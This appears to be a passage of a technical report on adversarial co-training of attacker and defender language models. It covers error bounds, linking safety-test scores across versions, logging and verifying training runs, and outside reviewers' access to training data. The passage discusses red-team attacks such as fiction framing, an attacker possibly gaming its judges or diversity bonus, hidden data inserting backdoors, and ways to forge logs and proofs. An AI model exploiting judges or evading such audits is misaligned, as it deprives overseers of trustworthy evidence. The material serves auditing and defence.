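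Suppose the initial dataset matches D. The first classifier is wrong on at most ε of cases. Its errors make up half of the second dataset, so the second classifier can repeat at most a share 2ε of them, and the two are wrong together on at most 2ε² of cases. The same reasoning gives at most 3ε² for the first and third classifiers and 6ε² for the second and third. A vote of three fails only where at least two are wrong, so

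error ≤ 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε².

If ε is 1%, three rounds reduce the error to at most 0.11%.

After that, progress can stall. For any larger number of rounds, Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which the vote is still wrong on at least ε²/8 of D. The classifiers in this case share a small set of errors. This set makes up at most ε/2 of each round's errors, so a new classifier can fail on all of it and stay within its allowed error.

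This is a worst case, so the team also simulated 100 sequences of rounds on an image dataset and 50 on an NLI dataset, changing only the randomness in training. The average error levelled off above zero, although a perfect score was possible. The paper's appendix suggests that the sequences changed rank over time. On the image data, the error after four rounds barely predicted the error after 25 (a correlation of 0.18). The team concludes that sequences keep their rank because the spread between them stayed steady, but the spread would also be steady if they swapped places. The error after 25 rounds correlated more strongly with how often the vote failed on cases that two early classifiers had both got wrong (0.46).

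Wrong labels make the problem worse. Suppose 4% of items have random yes-or-no labels. A classifier will be marked wrong on about half of those, or 2% of all items. If it is truly wrong on 1% of the rest, about two thirds of the collected errors come from the random labels. Bartolo and colleagues found a related trend in their data, where the share of questions that none of three checkers could answer correctly rose from 12% with the weakest model in the loop to 17% with the strongest.

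A hierarchical design can get past the ε² barrier. It treats the whole three-round procedure as a single step and runs three such steps, adding the errors of each step's vote to the data for the next. It then combines the three votes in a final vote. This reduces the error to the order of ε³. When ε is 1%, that is one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, ignoring constants. The design requires nine rounds of annotation instead of three, and a third level would require 27. The steps also have to run in sequence, because separate groups of annotators might find the same errors.

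### Which assumptions hold when the attacker learns

Co-training has no fixed distribution of attacks, since the attacks depend on what the attacker has learned to write. A team can measure progress on a fixed set of attacks, but that set will leave out any the attacker learns later.

The annotators in the theory find every kind of error in proportion to its frequency, but a trained attacker concentrates on whatever earns reward. Progress could therefore be slower than in the theory, because the defender never sees most of its own errors. The attacker could also prevent the stall, which depends on the shared core staying rare in the data. An attacker that discovered the core would attack it repeatedly.

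The learner must also reach the error level ε on each new dataset, which includes all past errors. A defender that trains for a fixed number of steps per round, as DACE's does, may not reach that level. But DACE and Active Attacks reuse old attacks, so they match the theory more closely than a method that trains only on the latest attacks.

The theory also assumes that a perfect classifier exists and that the labels are correct. In co-training, a judge supplies the labels, and a defender can learn the judge's systematic mistakes, though it can't learn random labels.

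Finally, the guarantee applies to a vote of all the classifiers, but developers normally release only the final defender. Even with a perfect learner, the theory limits only how many classifiers in the sequence can be bad, so the last one may still be bad. Therefore, neither the rapid early progress nor the later stall has been proven for co-training, although both are worth checking for.

### Keeping scores comparable

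The simplest precaution is to give each version of a test a number or date and never mix scores from different versions. To convert scores between versions, researchers need items that appear in both or models that have taken both.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) splits a large benchmark into parts and puts them on one scale by having every model answer every item. This is rarely possible in exams for people, but a saved model can take any number of tests. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps a bank of anchor items, whose difficulty is already known. If a new model is too strong or too weak for the bank, a search program generates items that the model passes about half the time, and a reference panel of models places them on the existing scale.

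Converting old scores to new ones may involve more than adding a constant. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has published two versions of its time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that a system can complete. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) links the two versions using seven systems scored on both. On a logarithmic scale, the fitted slope is 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, if one system's old score is twice another's, its new score would be about 2.3 times the other's. The paper recommends choosing the shared systems or items in advance, to cover the full range of scores and several model families.

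### Linking two versions through anchors

Suppose defender A took version 1 of a safety test last year and defender B took version 2 this year. In this invented example, each version has 1,000 attacks, including 200 anchors that appear in both.

| ASR | 200 anchors | Other 800 attacks | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender A, version 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Defender B, version 2 | 10% | 30% | 26% |

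Defender A has the lower total, but B does better on the anchors. The Rasch model, which test designers have used since 1960, can estimate how A would have done on version 2. For an attack that succeeds with probability p,

log(p / (1 − p)) = strength of the attack − robustness of the defender.

For simplicity, this example treats all attacks within a group as equally strong. On the anchors, the left side is −1.39 for A and −2.20 for B, so A is less robust by 0.81. On the new attacks, it is −0.85 for B and should therefore be −0.04 for A, which corresponds to an ASR of 49%. Across all of version 2, A's ASR would be about 43%, compared with B's 26%. Because there are only 200 anchors, the 95% interval for A's ASR on version 2 is wide, roughly 32 to 55%.

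The calculation assumes that an attack's success differs between defenders only because their robustness differs. Bias against the model in the loop breaks this assumption. If the new attacks came from a search against B, they are unusually strong against B, and the estimate for A is too high.

Leaked anchors have the same effect. If B had trained on the anchors and its ASR on them were 5% instead of 10%, the estimate for A on the new attacks would rise from 49% to 67%. The anchors therefore need to stay out of training data. If A's weights still exist, the team should rerun A on version 2 to replace the estimate with a measurement.

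### Four generations of Gemma

Another way to keep tests comparable is to fix the program that generates the attacks and run it from scratch on each model. *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (Mitra, 2026) does this for four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. The program keeps a grid of attacks, sorted by strategy, encoding and type of harm, and repeatedly varies them to find the best one for each cell. Mitra ran it with three seeds per model, replayed each collection of attacks on the other generations, and published the code.

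The first version of the paper reported that safety got worse in the third generation and then recovered. A later version kept this pattern but changed the numbers, because the first had counted any response that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack.

| ASR, average of three seeds | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version of the paper | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Revised version | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |

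The correction affected replayed attacks even more. The old criterion had overstated their harmful successes by a factor of 6 to 16. The first version also described the rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 as statistically significant, whereas the revision describes it as only directional. The revision's description is better because, although Gemma 3 did worst with all three seeds, if two models were equally safe, one of them would still do worse with all three seeds one time in four.

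In a separate result, a judge model with 8 billion parameters gave copyright attacks a 100% success rate in every generation. Mitra then gave 52 saved responses to a 70-billion-parameter judge, which labelled only half of the copyright responses harmful, casting doubt on the 100% rate. Across all 52 responses, the two judges agreed on refusals 96% of the time, but their agreement on harm was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The sample is too small to give reliable rates for each type of harm.

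A published generator with a known seed also doesn't guarantee a stable measurement. In the first version, cybercrime attacks on Gemma 4 succeeded 2.8%, 50.0% and 91.7% of the time with the three seeds. A team that uses a generator as its benchmark should publish results from several seeds and save the attacks from each, so that others can replay them.

### What carries over to co-training

The evidence on bias applies best to co-training, because it concerns how people or programs select test items, no matter who writes them. It is another reason not to rank a co-trained defender against others using attacks from its own training run. The advice to keep every old round also applies, and it is easier to follow in co-training because the attacks and checkpoints already exist as files.

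The findings on training data are a weaker guide to safety training because they come from small models that chose an answer or located one in a passage, whereas a defender has to write a safe response and remain helpful. They are still a reason to test defenders on ordinary requests and on attacks from unrelated sources, since the gains from adversarial data often did not carry over to ordinary examples or to those from other sources.

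Using an automated attacker instead of human writers changes the practical limits the most. When Shirali and colleagues wrote, nobody had run more than 20 rounds with human writers, and they considered deeper hierarchies impractical. DACE's schedule already has ten rounds, so a nine-round hierarchy would be feasible. The computation needed to run nine defenders and combine their answers for every user would be a more serious problem.

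## What to log during training and how to prove the log is complete

Saved attacks and checkpoints help other people only if the log shows which attacker wrote each attack, which defender faced it and what happened next. A team can mostly solve this by deciding before training starts what to save. Showing that a log is complete is harder, because a developer can write a false log as easily as a true one.

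### One record for each exchange

The natural unit to log is the exchange, which consists of one attack, one response and one verdict. A defender that answers the same attack four times, as in DACE, produces four records.

| What to save | What a reviewer can find out from it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run, step and record number | The order of events, and whether records are missing | Someone can delete records without leaving a gap |
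| Starting prompt, with any conversation and files | What the attacker had to work with, and whether the request was harmless | Nobody can tell a correct refusal from an excessive one |
| Attacker checkpoint | Which version wrote the attack | Nobody can test whether that attacker would have written it |
| Defender checkpoint | Which version responded | A change in ASR could come from either model |
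| Full attack, with the attacker's reasoning and tool calls | What kinds of attack the defender trained on | Nobody can measure variety or overlap with test prompts |
| Full response, and whether it hit the length limit | Whether the defender was safe, helpful and coherent | A second judge has nothing to score |
| Sampling settings and seed | How much of the text came from chance | Nobody can regenerate the text or calculate its probability |
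| Judge version, instructions, raw output and verdict | Why the exchange counted as a success or a failure | A change of judge looks like a change in the defender |
| Each part of the reward | What the training encouraged | A failed attack that earned a bonus for variety may look successful |
| Whether the exchange contributed to an update, and its advantage | What the models learned from | Readers mistake everything generated for training data |

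The last field matters because models learn from only part of what they generate. Xu and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning method that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. In the first round, only about 135 of roughly 250 groups of answers carried any learning signal. A log without this field would make the training set look almost twice as large as it was.

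The same experiment shows why a log needs whole responses. With one seed, anyone who saw only the training signal would have thought the run was going well. The majority answer's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% between two updates. Over the same period, however, the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96%, because the model had started repeating itself endlessly.

The judge's raw output is more useful to log than the reward calculated from it. Qwen3Guard labels responses safe, unsafe or controversial, and Yu and colleagues count controversial responses as harmful when they train DACE. Nobody can work out from the reward alone how the ASR would change if controversial responses counted as safe.

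DACE also shows the value of saving each part of the reward separately. Its attacker labels each attack with a category of harm and a style, and the program uses these labels to award the diversity bonus, so an attacker could earn the bonus by mislabelling its attacks. Yu and colleagues had an independent classifier relabel 4,000 attacks at each of three points in training. It agreed with the attacker on both labels for 94 to 96% of them, and the attacks on which it disagreed had earned no more diversity bonus than the others. Relabelling the attacks requires their text, and comparing their bonuses also requires a separate record of the bonus.

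The final tests need records in the same format, because a published ASR comes from test responses rather than training responses.

### What totals, archives and discarded drafts leave out

The first time Xu and colleagues ran their refusal test, they saved only the total number of refusals for each checkpoint. The uncertainty in that total depends on how often the four answers to each of the 50 requests agree. A total of 100 refusals could mean that the model always refused 25 requests and never refused the other 25, or that it refused every request half the time. As a result, the team couldn't calculate a 95% interval for the majority-vote method's change in refusals in the first run, as it could for the second (−19.6 to −3.4 points) and the third (−8.0 to 7.0 points).

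For the mathematics results, the team published counts for each problem and checkpoint, and offers the full text, about 15 GB, on request. The counts are enough to recalculate the paper's results, but re-grading the answers requires the text. Re-grading matters much more in safety training, because judges disagree far more than programs that check mathematical answers.

Yu and colleagues plot four curves from DACE training logs that they say are released. The curves show how many cells of the attack grid the archive covers, how evenly it covers them, how many attacks it holds and how dangerous those attacks appear to be. A file with four numbers for each of 300 steps would be enough to draw them, and it wouldn't need to contain any attacks. They also say that readers can reproduce any row of the paper's main tables from the released logs, but for that the logs would have to include the test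 responses too. The paper's lists of released material include the defender's weights, the code and a redacted archive, but no training logs.

The archive cannot replace a log. By the paper's settings, DACE generates about 48,000 attacks, and the archive holds at most 4,000. It admits only successful attacks, and the program later deletes those that seem to have become weak. The archive's success and failure counts are also hard to interpret. The program multiplies them by 0.9 at the start of each round, and it counts a replay as a success if any of the four responses is unsafe, so an attack with a 10% chance of success per response would succeed in about 34% of replays. Numbered records would also settle the length of the run, which the paper leaves unclear. It lists 300 steps "per agent", but its schedule of ten rounds of 15 steps gives each model 150.

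Wallace and colleagues write that the intermediate calls in which GPT-Red's attacker tries out drafts "are discarded". That may mean only that the calls don't carry over into the defender's final attempt, and OpenAI may keep copies. Without copies, a reviewer couldn't tell an attack that worked on the first draft from one that took fifty, and so couldn't judge how hard the defender's weaknesses were to find. The reviewer would also lose the failed drafts, which are good evidence of what the defender can resist, and couldn't check whether the attacker stayed within its query limit. Because the calls sometimes return feedback from judge models, the drafts could also reveal that an attacker was learning to exploit the judges.

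Saving the drafts should require little change to the training loop, because the program must already keep the attacker's whole transcript until it updates the attacker on it. That transcript presumably includes the results of these calls.

### What storage costs

Text takes little storage space. A run of 300 steps with 512 exchanges each would produce 153,600 exchanges. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens and a token takes four bytes, the log would take up about 0.6 GB. DACE's settings imply fewer exchanges, about 96,000. Saving the probability of every token would roughly double the log's size.

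Model checkpoints take up much more space than the logged text. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, so saving 30 checkpoints each of the attacker and the defender takes 840 GB. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing them costs about $17 a month, compared with about a cent for the text. A team that trains only adapters can save just the adapters and one copy of the base model.

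An attacker like GPT-Red's would produce far more text. If each of the 153,600 exchanges came with 50 trial runs of 10,000 tokens, the log would grow to about 310 GB. That is still smaller than the checkpoints, so storage cost alone is a weak reason to discard the trial runs.

Repeating part of the training requires more than the weights. AdamW, the optimizer that DACE uses, keeps two running averages for each parameter, and training programs commonly keep a more precise copy of the weights as well. At four bytes per number, these add 84 GB to a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint, bringing it to 98 GB. A checkpoint that can resume training is therefore seven times the size of one that can only generate text.

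Which checkpoints to keep depends on the training schedule. DACE freezes its attacker while the defender trains, so one attacker checkpoint per round covers every new attack that the defender trains on in that round. Saving both models at the start and each model after each of its turns produces 22 checkpoints, which take up 308 GB. Recipes that update both models at every step have no such stopping points, so saving at regular intervals makes more sense.

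Checkpoints should also be close enough together to locate a failure. Yu and colleagues' tests at steps 150 and 300 showed that MAGIC's attacker had weakened, but not when. Saving every tenth step would narrow that down to ten steps. In the majority-vote experiment, the model collapsed after one, two and three updates with three different seeds, so a team can't plan its checkpoints around when it expects a collapse. It can keep every recent checkpoint for a short time and save them permanently if the reward or response length changes suddenly. The team should set this rule in advance, because otherwise it could delete the checkpoints that make the method look bad.

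### Showing that nobody changed the log later

Comparing a file's hash with one calculated earlier shows whether the file has changed. To check a whole log this way, a team can hash every record, hash those hashes in pairs, and repeat until one hash remains. This structure is a hash tree, or Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. Changing, removing or reordering any record changes the root.

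A tree also lets the team reveal one record without revealing the others. To prove that a record belongs to a log of 153,600 records, the team supplies the record and the 18 neighbouring hashes needed to recalculate the root. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes 576 bytes. The team should add a random value to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who suspects that the log contains a particular attack could hash a guess and check for a match.

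The timing of the hash matters most. If the team publishes a root hash only after training, it could have rewritten the log first. To prevent this, the team sends the root hash to an outside party at the end of each step, and that party records the time. The team then can't delete an embarrassing step after seeing the final results. The root hashes for 300 steps take up less than 10 kilobytes.

Even with commitments, a team could finish a run in private, edit the log, and then send the roots one by one as if training were still under way. The outside party can make this harder by supplying a fresh random number at the start of each round, which the program must use to choose that round's starting prompts. The team could also do five runs and reveal only the best, so it has to register each run before starting it and account for all of them afterwards.

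A commitment also can't show that the records were true when the team wrote them. Arithmetic catches some errors. The recipe fixes the number of exchanges per step, and in GRPO the advantages in each group must add up to zero, so a missing response usually leaves a mismatch. In DACE, a reviewer can recalculate the archive's success and failure counts from the logged replays. But a careful forger can make all the numbers agree. A stronger test is to compare the log with the model weights, which contain traces of the training data.

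### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021 as a way for developers to show that they had trained a model themselves. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes using the method to check what data a developer trained on. It describes the proof as a series of checkpoints, each with a list of the data used to reach it and other information, such as the optimizer state.

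A verifier picks a checkpoint, W₁, repeats the training up to the next reported checkpoint, W₂, and obtains its own version, V. Ordinary hardware gives slightly different results each time, so the verifier accepts small differences. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, give this measure of the error:

error = |V − W₂| / ½(|V − W₁| + |W₂ − W₁|).

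The error is the distance between the verifier's result and the reported one, divided by the average distance the two versions moved during the segment. If the error exceeds a chosen tolerance, the verifier rejects the segment. Repeating every segment would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier checks only a few, such as those with unusually large changes in the weights.

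Other researchers soon found ways to forge these proofs. In the simplest forgery, the developer claims that training started from the finished model. A developer can also choose starting weights close to the final model, construct or reorder training data so that each update moves the weights in a desired direction, or join two runs and hide the data used at the start of the second.

Proof-of-learning is also too weak for an audit because it protects only against forgers who use less computation than the original training took. That may be enough for its original aim of settling who owns a model, since a thief who has to use that much computation could have trained one. But a developer with something to hide may be willing to use far more.

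### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues set the stricter goal of showing that a particular dataset, and no other, produced a model. Before training, the developer hashes every training example, combines the hashes with a random number and hashes the result to get a seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in one example gives a completely different order, so if the developer substitutes another dataset afterwards, the checkpoints will not match that dataset's order.

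The developer then trains as usual, saving checkpoints, and gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The verifier recalculates the seed and checks that it produces the reported starting weights and data order.

Next, the verifier looks for signs that the model learned each part of the data when the developer says it did. A language model predicts a text best just after training on it, then gradually gets worse. Choi and colleagues measure this by subtracting the model's error on a training example from its average error on texts it wasn't trained on. If the developer reported the run accurately, the measure for each part of the data peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that part. If the developer instead filled a gap with averages of two real checkpoints, those averages lack these peaks.

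A related test estimates the largest share κ of the examples that the developer could have skipped. For each example, the verifier calculates how much its measure rose during the segment in which the model supposedly trained on it, then finds the level below which 10% of unseen texts fall. About 10% of any skipped examples should also fall below this level, so if 4% of all the examples in the segment do, κ can be at most 4/10, or 40%. This is only an upper limit, so a high value is a reason to retrain the segment but doesn't prove that anything is missing.

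Finally, the verifier looks for unusually large weight changes between checkpoints and retrains the suspicious segments. Choi and colleagues tested the protocol mainly on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and 18 segments. The new tests used 1% of the data and about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any retraining. Retraining one segment adds 5.6%.

| What a dishonest developer does | Result in the experiments |
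|---|---|
| Joins two runs together | The weights jump, and the model shows no memory of earlier data |
| Invents checkpoints by averaging real ones | The expected peaks are missing |
| Claims data that the model never trained on | The test for skipped data detects even small omissions |
| Trains on extra, undisclosed data | The memory test fails, but retraining the segment reveals it |

Extra data is the hardest case because the verifier can't test for examples it has never seen. If the developer adds data to half of the 18 segments, retraining two at random has a 76% chance of including at least one of them. If only two segments contain extra data, the chance falls to 22%. Large additions to a few segments also cause a jump in the weights, but modest ones don't. Even a small amount of hidden data may be enough to insert a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it sees a particular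 trigger. The protocol can also miss small direct changes to the weights, and perhaps changes that the developer disguises by using a lower learning rate than reported. Choi and colleagues present it as an opening proposal and don't guarantee that it is secure.

### What carries over to co-training

Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning or to models that train together, because the training data do not exist in advance. A developer needs the data to calculate the seed that fixes the data order.

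Parts of the original protocol still work for co-training. Co-training often starts from a published model, so anyone can compare the first defender checkpoint with the public one, which prevents a developer from choosing convenient starting weights. DACE's attacker first trains on a fixed set of about 40,000 examples, and the original protocol should cover this stage with little change.

Choi and colleagues also describe a version for data that arrive in large batches, with a new seed for each batch. DACE's schedule nearly fits this version. Its attacker stays frozen for 15 defender steps, each with 64 new attacks, so it could write all 960 attacks before those steps begin. The developer would then hash the attacks and use the hash to set their order and choose which old attacks to replay. This would be weaker than the original version, because a developer who knows the defender's current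 weights could design the batch to suit those weights.

The memory test would have to change, because GRPO makes some of the defender's responses less likely. A verifier could check whether responses with positive advantages gained more probability over a segment than those with negative advantages, but each step changes the weights only slightly, so the difference might be too small to detect.

Retraining a segment is the most useful check for co-training. The verifier starts from a full checkpoint and applies the updates using the logged texts and rewards, without generating anything. Small rounding differences therefore can't change the attacks, whereas in a full replay they do. If the developer left out exchanges that affected the defender, the recalculated weights should differ from the next checkpoint. The verifier can now require an exact match if both the original run and the retraining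 use deterministic software.

This test can't reliably detect changes to groups in which every response earns the same reward, because those groups have almost no effect on the weights. If the defender gave a harmful response every time in a group, a developer could replace that group with one in which the defender always refused, and the weights would come out almost the same. The log would then omit the defender's worst failures during training. A commitment at the end of each step prevents the developer from making this change later, but not before sending the commitment.

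### Testing whether the attacker wrote the logged attacks

A verifier can check a logged attack by loading the saved attacker, giving it the logged starting prompt and calculating how likely it was to write that attack. Co-training allows this check, unlike ordinary training data, because the model that supposedly wrote the data still exists.

A low probability is not suspicious in itself, since any long text is unlikely. The verifier has to compare it with what the attacker would normally produce. For each token x_t, the verifier calculates its surprise, −log p(x_t), and subtracts the entropy H_t, which is the average surprise of all the tokens the attacker could have chosen at that point:

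S = Σ (−log p(x_t) − H_t).

If the attacker sampled the text with the recorded settings, S averages zero. Suppose an attack has 200 tokens with an average entropy of 1.0, close to what Bullwinkel and colleagues measured for AdvGRPO's attackers, and the surprise of each token has a standard deviation of 1.5. S should usually be within about 42 of zero. If someone pasted an attack from elsewhere with an average surprise of 3.0 per token, S would be about 400. Real text is less regular than this, so the verifier should set the threshold using new samples from the same checkpoint.

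The check needs the exact attacker checkpoint, or one very close to it. In DACE, the saved attacker from each round would cover all the new attacks in the defender's batches. The old attacks that DACE replays are harder to check, because the attacker was changing when it wrote many of them. GPT-Red's attacker submits its attack as a file instead of typing it as its answer, and it can write code to assemble the attack. A verifier would have to calculate the probability of the code and commands, then run them to see whether they produce the logged attack. The calculation requires the results of the intermediate calls, because they influenced what the attacker wrote next.

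The same calculation works for the defender. If a developer replaced harmful responses in the log with refusals, the saved defender would probably assign those refusals a very low probability.

However, a selective log can pass, because a developer could generate ten attacks for each prompt and log only the weakest, which still came from the attacker. To check for this, the verifier can sample new attacks from the checkpoint and compare their styles and success rates with those in the log. Fixing the seed for every request before the run begins is a stronger remedy. With deterministic software, each prompt and seed then produce exactly one attack, so the developer can't generate several and choose among them. A verifier could regenerate a random sample of the logged attacks and require identical text.

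Choi and colleagues did not test a check of this kind, and the DACE paper does not report one. Before relying on such a check, a team should measure its error rate by adding attacks from other sources to a genuine log and counting how many the check catches. Outsiders could not do this for DACE with the public release, because Yu and colleagues withhold the attacker's weights to prevent misuse and redact operational details.

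## Giving outside reviewers access to the log

The records from which a reviewer can learn most about co-training are also the riskiest to hand over. A record of a successful attack contains a prompt that got past a safety-trained model, and often the harmful answer too. Attackers can still use such prompts after the defender has learned to resist them, because many also work on other models, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found with AdvGRPO's attacks. Companies can patch the models they host, but not copies of open weights that people have already downloaded.

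If the developer shares nothing, outsiders have to take its word for what happened. Most practical arrangements fall between sharing nothing and releasing the full log, and they differ in what a reviewer can check.

### What each form of access allows

| Form of access | What a reviewer can check | What the reviewer still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anything in the log, including the judge's accuracy and overlap with test prompts | Keep the attacks away from people who would use them |
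| Redacted examples | What some of the attacks looked like | Find out how common each kind was, or test whether it works |
| Labels without text | Totals, uncertainty and changes during the run | Find out whether the labels are right |
| Supervised reading on the developer's premises | The text and verdicts of every record the developer opens | Publish the evidence freely |
| Queries answered by the developer | Particular facts and totals | Detect a false answer, unless there is something to compare it with |

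Bullwinkel and colleagues print some of AdvGRPO's attacks in redacted form. These show how an attacker presents a harmful request as fiction. To confirm that nearly all the attacks did this, readers would need the whole set, or a sample that Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't choose.

Chang and colleagues, who compared the weaknesses of 150 small models, released their code, the models' weights and the judge's labels for each prompt, but they do not list the responses among the released materials. Anyone can use the labels to recalculate how closely two models' weaknesses match, but checking the judge's labels requires reading the responses. Two of the researchers did this for 1,200 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. Sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation between two models by 0.156 according to the researchers' labels and by 0.203 according to the judge's labels on the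 same responses.

Outsiders can partly make up for the missing responses in this case, because the prompts come from public collections and anyone can rerun the models. Labels from a co-training run would be much less useful if the developer kept both the attacks and the defender private, because outsiders could then check only whether the numbers are consistent.

Labels can also reveal more than a developer intends. Chang and colleagues identified a model's pretraining run from 75 candidates 98% of the time, using its failure rates on 50 random prompts. A reviewer might use a similar comparison to check that the defender in a log and the released model share a base model. It would not work well for telling apart two defenders trained from the same base, since their weaknesses are nearly identical.

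*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists established precautions from other industries for supervised reading: on-site reading rooms, escorts, staff screening, accounts that expire and records of every file a visitor opens. Apart from full release, only reading on site lets a reviewer compare the judge's verdicts with the responses.

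When the evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about it. Anthropic also supplied the unredacted report so that METR could judge whether the redactions in the public version were justified. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but called several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Questions and answers were enough to find gaps in an argument, but they would be less useful for finding a record that the developer had left out of a log.

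A developer could make its answers to reviewers' queries more trustworthy by using zero-knowledge proofs to show that each answer follows from a log it had committed to, without revealing the log. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools probably have to become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

### An audit by random sampling

A reviewer can limit how common something is in a log without reading all of it. Suppose the reviewer wants to know whether the defender trained on near-copies of the prompts in a public test, which would make its score on that test misleading. If near-copies make up a share p of the records, the probability that n randomly drawn records include none is

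(1 − p)^n.

If near-copies make up at least 1% of the log, the chance that 299 random records include none is at most 0.99^299, or about 4.95%. A reviewer who reads 299 random records and finds no near-copy can therefore say with 95% confidence that near-copies make up less than 1% of the log.

Showing that the share of near-copies is below p takes a sample of roughly 3/p records with no near-copies in it, whatever the size of the log. For a share of 0.1%, that is 2,995 records. A sample of 299 only shows that the share is below 1%. In the earlier example of a log with 153,600 exchanges, 1% is 1,536 exchanges, so the log could still contain a thousand near-copies.

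If the reviewer finds one near-copy among the 299 records, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. The reviewer shouldn't keep reading records until the result looks better. A plan that allows one near-copy and still supports the 1% claim needs 473 records, and the reviewer has to choose it before starting.

Reviewers who overlook one near-copy in five need 373 clean records instead of 299. A low average can also hide a problem in one part of the run. If all the near-copies came from 10 of 300 equal steps, they could make up 1% of the records in the log but 30% of the records from those steps. This is a real concern in co-training because the attacks change as the attacker learns. A reviewer who cares about the end of training should draw a separate sample from it.

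### When the developer chooses the records

The calculation works only if every record is equally likely to be drawn. If 10% of a log is near-copies, the developer can easily pick 299 records that include none. To the reviewer, these would look the same as a random sample from a log with no near-copies, so the reviewer could conclude nothing about the other records.

Letting the developer choose the seed for a random draw is hardly better. If near-copies make up 3% of the log, about one in 9,000 random samples of 299 entries will contain none of them. A computer can try 9,000 seeds in moments, so the developer can search for a seed that produces such a sample and report that one.

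The order of events prevents this. The developer commits to the log before anyone draws the record numbers. The draw uses a source of randomness that the developer can't predict or control, such as a public lottery. The developer must then produce those records and prove that they belong to the committed log.

Some of the chosen records may be too dangerous or too confidential to show. The reviewer should count each of these as a near-copy, because otherwise the developer could hide near-copies by withholding them. With 5 of 299 records withheld and the rest clean, the upper limit is about 3.5% instead of 1%. A reviewer who can read the withheld records on site, even without permission to quote them, doesn't have to assume they are near-copies.

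All of this concerns the log. If the developer left exchanges out before committing to it, a perfectly random sample won't include them.

### Attacks that the attacker never found

Even with full access to the log, a reviewer can see only the attacks that the attacker wrote. That is enough to check whether the defender trained on near-copies of a test, which would make the test less informative. But if the log contains no attacks of a certain style, the reviewer learns only that the defender never practised against that style, not whether such attacks would work.

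Suppose an AdvGRPO attacker presents nearly every request as fiction. A reviewer who samples 299 records might find that the defender resists almost all of these attacks by the end of training, but would learn almost nothing about how it handles other kinds. Similarly, the attacks used to train DACE's 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender were single prompts, so even a reviewer who read the entire log would not have seen how weak it was against multi-turn attacks.

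A reviewer with access to the saved attacker can use it to generate more attacks, but these will mostly resemble the ones it could already write. To find other kinds of attack, the reviewer needs an attacker from outside the run. The log can still help by showing which styles are rare or missing, so that the reviewer can direct the outside attacker toward those styles.

### What reviewers can see at Anthropic

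In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside it with access like an employee's. The pledge, which Gyges (2026) quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, covers training pipelines as well as finished models. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six people and that the company can't veto their conclusions.

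Anthropic gives training information as an example of what it considers too commercially sensitive to publish, and says it is giving evaluators deep access instead. That access therefore seems to include generated training data, though this is only implied. "Employee-like" is also ambiguous, because companies restrict what their own employees can see.

A developer may redact important evidence from an outside review, as Anthropic did with METR's first major report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report is about how much AI speeds up the company's research, not about training data. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did this to remove confidential information that could help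 other developers move faster. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

Anthropic redacted nothing from an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was done under weaker terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Redaction was heavier when METR later had deeper access, presumably because it had seen more confidential information. An audit of a training log would use some of the most sensitive material of all, so the published version would probably omit much of the evidence for its conclusion.

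Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too small, its staff have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed the social ties and that it shares a research centre with some laboratory staff. These concerns are good reasons to want audits that a different reviewer could repeat, though they don't make any particular finding wrong.

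### What reviewers can see at OpenAI

OpenAI is more explicit about training data. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's description of what assessors may receive, which includes "training and evaluation data", depending on what each assessment needs. The details come partly from that description and partly from the organisations' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

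| Reviewer | Assignment | Training material in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models undermine their developers' control | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and evaluation, monitoring records |
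| Transluce | Six weeks from early December 2026, reviewing tests of alignment | Many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs |
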